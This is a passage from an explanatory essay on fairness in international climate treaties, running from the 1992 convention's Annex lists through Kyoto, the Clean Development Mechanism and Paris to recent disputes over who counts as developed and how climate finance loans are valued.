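Posner and Weisbach's point about ignorance has some force, but only for emissions before 1990, when the UN's climate scientists first reported. Beynon and colleagues found that counting only from then lowers the Annex I share of emissions, which weakens but does not remove the argument that rich countries should do more because they contributed more to the problem. On balance, the objection defeats the claim that living Americans are guilty, but not the claim that the United States owes something. It also does not affect the argument that rich countries should do more because they have greater capacity. The warning that states will not sign what they think is against their interests proved accurate within a few years of Rio.

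### The convention's lists

Article 3.1 of the 1992 climate convention repeats the principle and adds the words "and respective capabilities". It says that developed countries "should take the lead". The preamble notes that most past and current emissions came from developed countries, but as the International Institute for Environment and Development's *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* points out, the negotiators did not link this fact to anyone's duties. The guide also describes how the United States tried to limit the legal effect of Article 3. The principles merely guide the parties, and other principles may apply too. The word "principles" appears in the treaty's operative articles only in the title of Article 3, and a footnote explains that article titles are there only to help the reader.

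The duties themselves are in Article 4. Under Article 4.1, every party must do such things as count its emissions, report them and draw up a national programme. The heavier duties fall on countries named in two lists:

- Annex I contains the countries that belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the club of rich market economies, together with Russia, Ukraine and other former communist countries of Europe. Under Article 4.2 they undertook to adopt policies to limit their emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels by 2000.
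- Annex II contains only the OECD countries from Annex I. Under Article 4.3 they also had to pay.

The lists follow the two grounds fairly closely. Rich countries with large past emissions had to limit their emissions and provide money, while the former communist countries, which had emitted heavily but were short of money, only had to limit their emissions. Negotiators could have sorted countries by income, or by past or per-person emissions. According to IIED, they preferred lists because these were simple and avoided arguments over whether a particular country counted as developed. The lists fitted Turkey badly. It went on both because it belonged to the OECD, although it was much poorer than the other members and had emitted less. It refused to join the convention until the parties agreed in 2001 to take it off Annex II. Mexico and South Korea joined the OECD in the 1990s but stayed off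 both lists. The convention never defined "developing country", and in practice the term came to mean every party outside Annex I.

The emissions aim for 2000 was weak. According to the United Nations University, the European Community, Japan and most other countries wanted a target, but the United States opposed it, so the parties made the aim voluntary. Few rich countries met it, and those that did included Russia, whose industry had collapsed.

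The promise to pay was firmer in form. Article 4.3 of the convention (United Nations, 1992) obliges the Annex II countries to provide "new and additional" money to cover the full cost of developing countries' reports and the "agreed full incremental costs" of their other measures. Incremental cost is what a country spends to comply beyond what it would have spent anyway. If a coal plant costs 1 billion dollars over its life and a cleaner plant with the same output costs 1.2 billion, the incremental cost is 200 million. Negotiators had used the same idea in the ozone treaty two years earlier. But the word "agreed" meant that the international fund had to approve each measure and its cost. The convention also set no total, no deadline and no share for each donor, so a government could pay very little without clearly breaking the rule.

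Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties of their commitments" on finance and technology. The article also calls economic development and the eradication of poverty the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries.

Many developing countries have read Article 4.7 as a condition, so that they owe nothing if the money does not come. The wording is less definite, because "will depend" can be either a legal condition or a prediction that poor countries will do less if they get less. The convention names nobody to decide whether the rich countries have paid enough, and it does not state that the duties lapse if they have not. This made little difference in 1992 because developing countries' duties were so light. Article 4.7 mattered more later, because it gave them a reason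 to refuse new duties until the old promises were paid. It addresses the complaint about delivery in an unusual way, by letting the poorer party hold back its own performance, although it cannot make anyone pay.

### The Berlin Mandate

At the first COP, held in Berlin in 1995, the parties concluded that the aims for 2000 were inadequate and agreed to negotiate a stronger treaty. Developing countries refused to accept binding cuts. According to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*, they argued that responsibility lay with the Annex I countries and that their own limited resources had to go to development. Under the resulting decision, called the Berlin Mandate, the new treaty would set numerical limits for Annex I countries and "not introduce any new commitments" for anyone else.

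Morrissey (1996), in *Global Climate Change*, a briefing for the US Congress, recorded that the small island states wanted Annex I countries to cut their emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2005. These states are developing countries, and they wanted the cut because the sea threatened to cover them. The EU proposed a cut of 10 per cent by 2005 and 15 to 20 per cent by 2010. The United States wanted later dates and more flexibility.

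Some members of Congress already worried that unequal duties would put American firms at a disadvantage. Critics also noted that there was no procedure for moving a developing country into Annex I as it grew richer. Timothy Wirth, the American official responsible for the negotiations, spoke of a developing country's "graduation to compliance", but the Berlin Mandate ruled this out for the time being. The lack of a graduation procedure was probably the mandate's most serious flaw, because a poor country's exemption is easier to defend if everyone knows what would end it.

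### The Senate's mirror image

In June 1997 Robert Byrd, a Democratic senator from the coal state of West Virginia, introduced a resolution with Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Byrd told the Senate that what was good for "the developed goose" should be good for "the developing gander". The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997) shows that he mainly feared factories would move to countries without emissions limits, taking American jobs with them and emitting as much as before.

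Wendell Ford of Kentucky complained that the treaty amounted to a foreign aid package "paid for with American jobs". His complaint reverses the ladder-kicking charge by casting America as the country that the limits would hold back.

The resolution, which the Senate passed unanimously that July, advised the president not to sign any agreement that set new limits for Annex I countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". It also advised against signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so the vote was a reliable sign that the Senate would reject such an agreement.

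The senators had different reasons for their vote. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Hagel doubted that warming was a problem at all, while Byrd thought that it probably was and wanted a treaty that would work. Byrd said that each country's limit should reflect its level of development and could start modestly, and that he had no wish "to choke off Mexico's development or China's development". So he accepted duties that differed in strictness or timing, but he objected to a "free pass" that left some countries with no limit at all. He also dismissed the contribution ground, saying that "the time for pointing fingers is over."

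The evidence for the predicted damage was poor. Ford spoke of 600,000 lost jobs a year, Hagel cited a trade union estimate of 1.25 to 1.5 million, and an article that Hagel put into the record suggested 250,000. The Clinton administration had promised its own economic study but abandoned it. Hagel had stronger evidence in a draft study for the Department of Energy, which covered six heavy industries, including steel, cement and aluminium. It found that limits on rich countries alone would mostly move production and emissions elsewhere.

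### What Kyoto required

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997, less than five months after the Senate's vote, and kept to the Berlin Mandate. Annex I countries agreed to cut their combined emissions of six greenhouse gases by at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average over 2008 to 2012. A UNFCCC negotiating text from earlier that year listed 5, 15 and 20 per cent as bracketed alternatives, so the parties had settled on the lowest. The protocol set no numerical limits for developing countries.

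Each Annex I country had its own target, which determined how much it could emit over the five years:

assigned amount = base-year emissions × (100% + target) × 5

Japan emitted about 1,261 million tonnes in its base year and had a target of −6 per cent, so its assigned amount for the five-year commitment period was 1,261 × 0.94 × 5, or roughly 5,930 million tonnes. A country that emitted less than its assigned amount could sell the difference to one that emitted more.

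The targets also differed widely among the rich countries. Australia and Iceland could increase their emissions. The EU's fifteen members accepted a joint cut of 8 per cent and divided it by wealth and circumstances, so Germany had to cut by 21 per cent while Spain could increase its emissions by 15 per cent. All these countries had limits, but the limits varied, which was the kind of differentiation Byrd said he wanted.

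The results below come from Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen's 2016 *Climate Policy* study of compliance. They include forests and other land under Kyoto's accounting rules, but not credits bought abroad.

| | Target for 2008–2012 (against base year) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | −21% | −24% |
| Spain | +15% | +20% |
| Japan | −6% | −2% |
| Russia | 0 | −36% |
| Ukraine | 0 | −57% |
| Canada (withdrew) | −6% | +18% |
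| United States (never ratified) | −7% | +10% |

Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. The protocol could take effect only once Annex I countries with 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States had 36 per cent, so without it the others needed Russia to ratify. Russia did so in 2004, and the protocol came into force in February 2005, more than seven years after Kyoto.

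### The Clean Development Mechanism

Developing countries had no emission limits under Kyoto, but they could sell emission cuts to countries with limits. This arrangement grew out of a 1997 proposal by Brazil to base rich countries' targets on how much each had contributed to warming, and to fine those that missed their targets. The fines would have gone into a fund for clean projects in developing countries. Negotiators rejected that basis for targets but, with strong American support, turned the fund into a market called the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM).

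Suppose a company wants to build a 100-megawatt wind farm in India that will generate about 200,000 megawatt-hours a year. It starts by estimating the baseline, meaning the emissions that would occur without the project. If the grid emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour, the baseline is 180,000 tonnes a year. The company must also show that the project is additional, which means that it would not go ahead without the income from credits. An independent auditor checks these claims, the Indian government gives its approval, and the CDM's executive board registers the project. Once the wind farm is running, the company meters its output, and an auditor verifies the figures. The board then issues one credit for each tonne saved:

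credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

Leakage means emissions that the project causes elsewhere. For a wind farm the last two terms are close to zero, so the company earns nearly 180,000 credits a year, minus 2 per cent that the board sets aside to help poor countries adapt to climate change. A Japanese power company might buy the credits and emit that much more than it otherwise could.

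So even when the mechanism works perfectly, it moves an emissions cut from Japan to India without increasing the total cut. This can still be worthwhile, since the cut may be cheaper in India and the Indian company gets paid. The G77, the bloc of developing countries, had complained that rich countries would use an earlier version of the idea to avoid cutting emissions at home.

If the wind farm would have gone ahead anyway, world emissions rise, because the Japanese company emits more and nobody emits less. Nobody can measure the baseline, because it describes something that never happens, and both buyer and seller gain when it is too high. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Raphael Calel, Jonathan Colmer and colleagues compared subsidised Indian wind farms with similar or less profitable ones that companies built without credits. They concluded that at least 52 per cent of the credits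 went to projects that companies would very probably have built anyway.

### The HFC-23 windfall

The most notorious CDM projects had nothing to do with energy. HFC-23 is a waste gas from the manufacture of HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for Teflon. Factories produced about 3 tonnes of it for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, and those in developing countries usually released it into the air. Under Kyoto's rules, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A factory that burned the gas instead therefore earned, for each tonne of refrigerant it made,

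0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits

At 10 euros a credit, this was worth about 3,500 euros, while burning the gas cost about 70 euros, or less than 20 cents a credit. Michael Wara, a lawyer at Stanford, calculated in *Nature* in 2007 that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. He expected buyers to spend about 4.7 billion euros on the credits by 2012, while installing and running the equipment would cost less than 100 million.

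The waste had become more valuable than the product, which gave factories a reason to make more of both. The CDM's rules allowed credits only for existing plants and capped the output that counted. A decision listed by the UNFCCC shows that from 2005 the parties discussed what to do about new plants. The caps did not solve the problem. Lambert Schneider, a German researcher, examined the monitoring reports in 2011 and found that two plants produced less HFC-23 while they could not claim credits and more once they could. The EU stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

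Only nineteen plants took part, eleven in China and five in India, yet they had earned about half of all CDM credits by 2010. The projects did stop a very powerful greenhouse gas from reaching the air, but rich countries could have had the same result for about a fiftieth of the price by paying the incremental cost, as Article 4.3 envisaged. Some of the difference went to the Chinese government, which took 65 per cent of the revenue from these credits, and the rest went to factory owners and traders. Africa had only about 3 per cent of CDM projects. This matters for the complaint about delivery, because a market can deliver money reliably and still send it to the wrong people.

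### What happened to emissions

Shishlov and his colleagues found that all 36 countries that took part fully in Kyoto's first period complied, although nine of them needed to buy credits or allowances. Together the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed. But about 2.2 billion tonnes of this was "hot air", spare allowances that Russia, Ukraine and others held because their economies had shrunk after 1990, before countries negotiated the targets.

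World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, by contrast, rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, and China accounted for well over half of the increase. Byrd had warned that China's emissions would overtake those of the United States by 2015. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency reported that this had happened in 2006, though the average Chinese person still emitted only about a quarter as much as the average American. According to *global emissions limitation framework*, which uses official US figures, American net emissions peaked at 19 per cent above the 1990 level.

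The senators were right, then, that a treaty without limits for large developing countries could not control world emissions. Their prediction about jobs is harder to defend. American manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in 2010, even though the United States had no Kyoto limit. Competition from China, automation and a severe recession caused the losses.

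The countries that did have limits are a better test of the mirror-image charge. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) compared countries with and without Kyoto targets. Greener countries may have been more likely to accept targets, which would make the treaty look more effective than it was. To correct for this, the economists used membership of the International Criminal Court, which is linked to a willingness to join treaties but should not affect emissions directly. They found that a target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but did not reduce its carbon footprint, which includes the emissions from making its imports. In a later paper they found that Kyoto raised the carbon content of imports from countries without targets by about 8 per cent. Some production probably moved abroad, or grew faster there than it would have otherwise.

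Other studies disagree about whether the domestic cut was real. Nada Maamoun (2019) compared the countries with targets to a modelled counterpart, built from data on countries without targets, and also found a reduction of about 7 per cent. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) built a separate comparison for each country and found little evidence that the treaty had reduced the large emitters' emissions. The higher estimate amounts to around 600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, little more than the growth in China's emissions in a typical year of the 2000s.

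Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, argued that the protocol could not work because it did not cover the United States and China, the two largest emitters. Other countries agreed to a second period, from 2013 to 2020, but Japan, Russia and New Zealand accepted no targets for it. The countries with targets produced less than 15 per cent of the world's emissions. Governments ratified the second period so slowly that it came into force on 31 December 2020, the day it ended.

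## Why did the Paris Agreement give up the fixed lists of countries?

The 1992 climate convention's lists failed because the parties could not keep them up to date. By 2009 China emitted more than the United States, and the United States refused any treaty that limited its own emissions but not China's. But the parties can add a country to Annex I only with that country's approval, and China did not agree. The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoids this problem by having no lists. Each country writes its own climate pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution. The agreement still treats rich and poor countries differently in what sort of pledge they should make, whether they pay, and how much they must report.

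### From Copenhagen to Durban

Governments had hoped to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol at COP15, held in Copenhagen in December 2009. When the talks stalled, Barack Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa worked out a short political text on the last day, the Copenhagen Accord. It still had two tables, one for the emissions targets of Annex I countries and one for the "actions" of developing countries, but each government filled in its own entry and nobody negotiated the numbers. The United States offered a cut of about 17 per cent from 2005 levels by 2020. China offered to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent over the same period. The second kind of pledge allows emissions to grow, because

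emissions = economic output × emissions per unit of output

China's economic output in 2020 was about 3.3 times its 2005 level, so it could keep this promise and still emit 80 to 100 per cent more than in 2005.

Several governments that had no part in negotiating the Copenhagen Accord refused to adopt it. Venezuela's delegate, Claudia Salerno, banged her hand until it bled to make her objection heard (Friedman 2015, *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis*). The COP only "took note" of the accord, but the parties adopted most of its content in decisions at Cancún a year later. The Cancún text also contains the only reference to rich countries' "historical responsibility" in any decision under the climate treaties. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, thinks negotiators would probably have removed those words. They survived because the Mexican hosts wrote the text themselves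 and presented it in the final hours as a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

The old division weakened further at COP17 in Durban in 2011. The EU wanted a treaty that would bind all the large emitters, and many small island states and least developed countries supported it, since they stood to lose most from warming. India resisted. Its environment minister, Jayanthi Natarajan, asked whether she was supposed to write a blank cheque on behalf of 1.2 billion Indians. The compromise called for an agreement with "legal force" that would be "applicable to all Parties". The two sides could not agree on wording for the CBDR principle, so they left it out. But the new agreement was to be "under the Convention", which let developing countries argue that the convention's principles still applied. Two years later, in Warsaw, the parties invited every country to submit a "contribution", a word that China and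 India preferred to "commitment".

### A phrase from Beijing

Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, broke the deadlock in November 2014 with a joint announcement in Beijing. The United States promised to cut its emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025. China promised for the first time that its carbon dioxide emissions would stop rising, around 2030. The two presidents also said the coming agreement should reflect CBDR and respective capabilities, "in light of different national circumstances". The parties adopted the phrase at the COP in Lima a month later and wrote it into the Paris Agreement.

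Rajamani explains why both sides could accept the addition. China and India could argue that it changed nothing, because the principle already referred to countries' capabilities, which change all the time. The United States could argue that it made the principle dynamic, so that a country's duties would grow with its economy. The agreed wording left open which countries owed what.

### How Paris divides the duties

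Article 2.2 states that countries will implement the agreement in a way that reflects equity and CBDR, with the new phrase attached. The other articles apply the principle differently to each subject:

| | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Making a pledge (4.2) | Must submit one and take measures aimed at achieving it | The same |
| Raising it (4.3) | Each new pledge "will" go beyond the last and reflect the "highest possible ambition" | The same |
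| Type of pledge (4.4) | Should cut total emissions across the whole economy | Should do more, and move towards such targets over time |
| Money (9) | Must provide it and report on it | May give it voluntarily |
| Reporting (13) | Must report in full | Must report, with flexibility for those that need it |

Lawyers distinguish between "shall", which creates a legal duty, "should", which recommends, and "will", which expresses an expectation. A government therefore breaks the agreement if it submits no pledge, but not if it submits a weak one or tries and fails to meet it. The least developed countries and small island states have even more latitude.

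The change from the lists is clearest in the reporting rules. Under the rules agreed in Katowice in 2018, a developing country that lacks the capacity to follow a requirement may use an easier version. For example, it can report on at least three greenhouse gases instead of seven, or send data three years old instead of two. It must state which requirement it cannot meet, explain why, and estimate when it will be able to. This is close to the graduation procedure that the Berlin Mandate lacked, though each country decides for itself whether it qualifies.

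Article 4.5 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* states that support "shall be provided" to developing countries and that more support will allow them to be more ambitious. It does not name who must provide the support, but it refers to Article 9, which does. It also drops the suggestion in Article 4.7 of the convention that poor countries' performance "will depend" on rich countries' payments. Article 4.7 is still in force because the convention is.

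### The dispute over "shall" and "should"

The first sentence of Article 4.4 nearly stopped the agreement on the last day of the talks. In the draft that delegates received in the early afternoon of 12 December 2015, developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by adopting economy-wide targets, while developing countries "should" continue enhancing their efforts. American officials noticed the "shall" and told the French hosts that they would not sign unless it became "should". According to Friedman, they objected that the word would make cuts binding for rich countries alone, restoring the division that the United States had spent years trying to remove, and that it would force Obama to seek the consent of a Republican-led Senate. A legal blog post, *the last minute correction to paris* (2015), explained that with "should" the sentence was a non-binding goal, which the president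 could accept on his own authority.

The two sides disagreed about how the word got there. Todd Stern, the chief American negotiator, said that it had never appeared in earlier drafts and was plainly a clerical error. Gurdial Singh Nijar spoke for the Like-minded Developing Countries, a group that included India and several oil producers and wanted to keep the strict division between rich and poor countries. He told Raman and Chiew, in their Third World Network account *Paris Agreement adopted after last minute ‘technical corrections’*, that the French had read him the sentence that morning as a concession to his group. He said that the group and the G77 had agreed to it, and he called the word the group's "super-red line". Both accounts may be true, since people who wanted the word would have taken a tired drafter's slip for a concession.

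Nijar's group told the European go-betweens that the Americans should raise the matter openly in the hall. Instead, after hurried talks between John Kerry, the US secretary of state, and Xie Zhenhua, China's chief negotiator, a clerk read out the change as part of a list of typographical errors. A typical entry in UNFCCC's *Editorial corrections to the text* replaces "the Paris Agreement" with "this Agreement". Nicaragua's delegate raised his flag to speak, but the chairman did not call on him. The parties adopted the agreement at 7.26 p.m.

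The change from "shall" to "should" hurt developing countries less in law than it seemed to. Rich countries were going to choose their own targets anyway, so "shall" would have obliged them to have an economy-wide target without fixing its size. The stronger complaint is about procedure. The Senate had told the president in 1997 what it would reject, and 18 years later the other governments were still adjusting the text to fit that vote. The United States did accept unequal legal duties elsewhere in the agreement, which says rich countries "shall" provide money and "shall" report on it, but the convention already obliged them to pay.

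### What the design gained and what it cost

Daniel Bodansky, an American law professor who once coordinated climate policy at the State Department, has long argued that a treaty's effect depends on how much it asks of countries, how many join and how well they comply. Asking for more tends to reduce participation and compliance. The Kyoto Protocol was strict on paper, but few of the large emitters accepted limits for its second period. By the time governments adopted the Paris Agreement, 187 countries had submitted pledges. Bodansky saw the agreement as a reasonable compromise that imposed legal duties for procedure but not for results.

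The Paris Agreement also has no list to go out of date. In September 2025, China announced that by 2035 it would cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak. This was its first target for an absolute cut across the whole economy, the kind that Article 4.4 encourages developing countries to adopt over time. Few would call the target ambitious, but a treaty that kept the Annex I list would probably not have obtained it, since China had refused binding limits for as long as the lists existed.

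Third World Network and many developing country negotiators stress what developing countries gave up. Under Paris, unlike Kyoto, every country has duties, and rich countries' binding limits have become recommendations. Edna Molewa, South Africa's environment minister, supported the agreement but pointed out that developing countries had taken on new legal obligations without firm promises of support. Her Indian counterpart, Prakash Javadekar, also accepted it but said that rich countries' actions fell far short of their fair shares.

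The comparison with Kyoto makes the loss look larger than it was, because Kyoto's binding limits did not constrain the United States or Canada. The criticism is much stronger on fairness, because nobody in the Paris system has the authority to tell a country that its pledge is too small. Every five years the parties review their collective progress, but they do not judge individual countries. Governments explain in their pledges why they consider them fair, and a common explanation is that the country produces only a small share of world emissions, which nearly every country could say. According to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), governments at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026 could not agree even on further guidance about the features a pledge should have, and postponed the matter to the next session.

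### Pledges with conditions

About four-fifths of the first round of pledges depended at least partly on outside help, and nearly all of these came from developing countries. Some gave two targets, one of them conditional on support. In its 2021 pledge, Ethiopia forecast that it would emit about 404 million tonnes in 2030 if it took no action. It promised to cut this by 14 per cent on its own, to about 347 million tonnes, and by 68.8 per cent with international support, to about 126 million. Indonesia offered 29 per cent in its first pledge and up to 41 per cent with support.

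The UN Environment Programme, which adds up the pledges every year, estimated in 2024 that carrying out the conditional parts as well would lower world emissions in 2030 by a further 3 billion tonnes or so, about 5 per cent. The global effect is modest because the largest emitters mostly make unconditional pledges, but for a country like Ethiopia the conditional part is most of the pledge.

A conditional pledge addresses the complaint about delivery, since the poor country owes the extra cut only if the money comes. But no donor signs these pledges, and they often don't specify how much money would satisfy the condition or who should pay it. If the cut does not happen, the poor country can blame the missing money, and the rich countries can reply that they never agreed to pay it.

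### Comparing pledges with rules of fairness

Researchers have tried to supply the judgement that the Paris Agreement leaves out. They take a total for world emissions that is compatible with a temperature limit, divide it among countries by some rule of fairness, and compare each country's share with its pledge. The result depends heavily on the rule. Two simple ones are:

allowance (keep present shares) = country's share of current emissions × world total

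allowance (equal per person) = country's share of world population × world total

Emissions of all greenhouse gases were about 57 billion tonnes in 2023, counted as carbon dioxide, and the UN Environment Programme puts the level compatible with 2 degrees at about 41 billion in 2030. The two rules then give the following allowances, in billions of tonnes:

| | Emissions in 2023 | Allowance for 2030, present shares | Allowance for 2030, equal per person |
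|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| India | 4.1 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Under the first rule, the United States and India must each cut emissions by 28 per cent. Under the second, the United States must cut its emissions by about 70 per cent in seven years, while India may increase its emissions by more than three-quarters.

Yann Robiou du Pont and colleagues compared the first round of pledges with five such rules in *Nature Climate Change* in 2017. The five included the two simple rules and others based on wealth, past emissions or a mixture like the one in Greenhouse Development Rights. China's pledge was weaker than all five rules required. India's and the United States' pledges each satisfied two, and the EU's satisfied three. Most developing countries' conditional pledges were more ambitious than the average of the five rules for 2 degrees. This supports Javadekar's complaint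 about the rich countries, but not its use in defending China.

In a second study, published in 2018, Robiou du Pont and Malte Meinshausen examined what happens if each country picks the rule that suits it best. They found that the pledges for 2030 added up to almost exactly the emissions this would produce. If countries kept choosing this way, the world would warm by about 2.3 degrees by 2100, even though each could claim to be following a fair rule for staying well below 2 degrees. They also estimated how much the world would warm if every country matched a given country's ambition, measured against each country's own most lenient rule. The estimates were 2.6 degrees for India's level of ambition, 3.2 for the EU's, 4 for the United States' and more than 5 for China's.

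A pledge that fails every fairness rule is unfair whichever rule one prefers, so fairness is not simply a matter of opinion. Some rules also have weaker support than others. Letting every country keep its present share of emissions rewards those that emitted most, and Rajamani and several co-authors argued in 2021 that no principle of international environmental law supports it. Without that rule, heavy emitters have fewer ways to justify their pledges.

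### When does a country stop being a developing country?

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered these questions in a July 2025 advisory opinion, which the General Assembly had requested after a campaign by Vanuatu. The opinion is not binding, but national courts and negotiators cite it. The court held that CBDR requires states to share the burdens of climate action equitably, taking account of their "historical and current contributions" to emissions as well as their capabilities. Rajamani regards the ruling as an advance, though she finds no compelling evidence in the treaties' texts that the parties ever agreed to base duties on past emissions. The court also held that countries are not completely free to set their own pledges, which together must be capable of meeting the temperature goal.

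The judges were less ambiguous about the categories of countries than the Paris negotiators had been. They described a spectrum from the most developed states to the least developed. In between are states that have "progressed considerably" since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and have the means to act on it. The court read "in the light of different national circumstances" as meaning that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static", which is essentially the American reading of the phrase from Beijing. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* noted that the court's reading departs from the usual practice at UN climate talks, where "developing" covers both high and low emitters.

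Judge Xue Hanqin of China objected. She counted 110 states in the middle group, compared with 40 developed and 44 least developed ones, and said the court gave no criteria for identifying it. She warned that this could undermine the division of burdens in the treaties. Rajamani agrees that there are no criteria, but replies that the other groups never had any either, since countries chose whether to go on the original lists.

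China and the Gulf states are the main cases in dispute. China's current emissions per person would already give it the same duties as Europe, but its past emissions per person would not. The case for heavier duties is simpler for Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, which are among the richest countries and the highest emitters per person. Their best argument against heavier duties is that they depend on selling oil and gas and would lose much of their income if the world stopped burning them. That is a good reason to give them more time, but not a good reason to make their duties as light as Ethiopia's.

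The quarrel is now mostly about who should pay, because Article 9 still refers to "developed country Parties" without listing them. Before COP29 in Baku in 2024, Switzerland and Canada each proposed a test that combined income with emissions. Under the Swiss proposal, donors would include any country among the ten largest emitters with an average income above about 22,000 dollars a year, adjusted for local prices. China and Saudi Arabia would have met this test, but India would not. Developing countries rejected such tests. The Baku decision encourages them to contribute voluntarily, without any effect on their status.

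Their refusal is partly self-interest, but it also has a basis in the history of the climate talks. A country that gives up its status loses something certain, while rich countries have often failed to keep their promises to it and to others. There may be an easier way, because a government may be more willing to give up a privilege than the label attached to it. In September 2025, for example, China announced that it would stop seeking new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations, while still calling itself a developing country.

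### The United States leaves

The United States obtained most of what it had asked for in Paris, including the end of the lists, pledges that each country writes for itself, and the word "should", and then left twice. Donald Trump withdrew during his first term, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, which took effect on 27 January 2026. Trump called the agreement "very unfair" to America, and critics argued that other large polluters could avoid comparable commitments, according to Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026). Byrd and Hagel had made the same complaint, and the Paris design was supposed to answer it. The complaint has persisted even though the lists are gone and every large emitter now has a pledge on the same timetable.

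On 7 January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States out of the 1992 convention. *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026) reported that no country had left it before, and that it is legally unclear whether a president can do so alone, since the Senate approved the treaty. Leaving would also make it harder for a later president to rejoin the Paris Agreement, which is open only to members of the convention. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to OKDiario's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*. The administration sent no delegation to COP30 or COP31.

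The US has also dropped Biden's pledge to cut its emissions by 61 to 66 per cent by 2035. The UN's latest emissions gap report projects 2.6 degrees of warming this century even if the other countries keep their pledges. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan 2026) notes that this is 0.3 degrees higher than the previous year's projection, partly because of the American withdrawal.

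Even so, the other members have stayed. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, counted 197 nations at the summit in Antalya, although the meeting failed to agree on its main political text. Kyoto almost collapsed when the United States rejected it, but the Paris Agreement has continued without its richest member. The United States will still have some legal duties, though no court can make it comply. The ICJ found that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, obliges all states to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that more capable states must do more.

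## Was the promised climate money paid, and did it reduce mistrust?

Rich countries kept their best-known promise of climate money, but two years late and mostly through loans. At the Copenhagen COP in 2009, they promised to mobilise 100 billion dollars a year for developing countries by 2020. Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, backed the figure the day before the talks were due to end, on condition that China and the other large emitters let outsiders check their emissions cuts.

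The accord allowed the money to come from public or private sources and did not define climate finance. Like the convention, it did not set each country's share.

The main count comes from the OECD, whose members include nearly all the donors. It put the total at 52 billion dollars in 2013, 83 billion in 2020 and 90 billion in 2021, which left rich countries about 27 billion short over the first two years of the promise. The total rose to 116 billion in 2022. It has stayed above 100 billion since, according to news.at's *UNO-Klimakonferenz mit Klimafinanzierung als "Dauerbrenner"*, which summarises the OECD's 2026 report. An analysis by Brazil, reported in *Urgent climate finance pleas at COP31 face a non-urgent response* (2026), puts the 2024 total at 137 billion.

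Recipients disputed this count from the start. When the OECD reported 62 billion dollars for 2014, India's finance ministry replied that the only hard figure it could find was 2.2 billion, the amount that dedicated climate funds had paid out. The ministry's test was very strict because it excluded ordinary aid projects with a climate purpose, but it had a fair complaint that an organization of donor countries was deciding what counted.

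### One loan, counted four ways

Most of the disagreement is about loans. Of the 116 billion dollars for 2022, about 92 billion was public money, and 69 per cent of that was loans. The OECD's climate total includes each loan at its face value, meaning the full sum lent. The alternative is the grant equivalent, which is the part of the loan that amounts to a gift:

grant equivalent = sum lent − present value of all repayments

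The present value is what future repayments are worth today, given that a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar now. Suppose a donor lends a country 100 million dollars at 2 per cent interest, to be repaid in 20 equal yearly instalments. Each instalment is 6.1 million, so the country pays back 122 million. The OECD's aid rules discount repayments from a lower-middle-income country at 7 per cent a year, which makes them worth 65 million today. The remaining 35 million of the loan is the gift.

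The answer depends on the discount rate:

| How to count the loan | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Face value | 100 |
| Grant equivalent, discounted at 4% | 17 |
| Grant equivalent, discounted at 7% | 35 |
| Grant equivalent, discounted at 10% | 48 |

The 4 per cent rate is close to what a rich government pays to borrow, so 17 million roughly measures the donor's sacrifice. Some African governments have to pay 10 per cent on the open market, and for them the loan is worth as much as a grant of 48 million. If the donor charged 6 per cent instead of 2, the grant equivalent at the OECD's 7 per cent rate would be under 8 million. That is too little to count as aid under the same rules, but the climate total would still include the full 100 million.

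The aid charity Oxfam publishes a rival estimate that counts only public money, values loans at their grant equivalent and discounts projects in which climate is a secondary aim. Its estimate for 2020 was 21 to 24.5 billion dollars, against the OECD's 83 billion, and for 2022 it was 28 to 35 billion, against the OECD's 116 billion.

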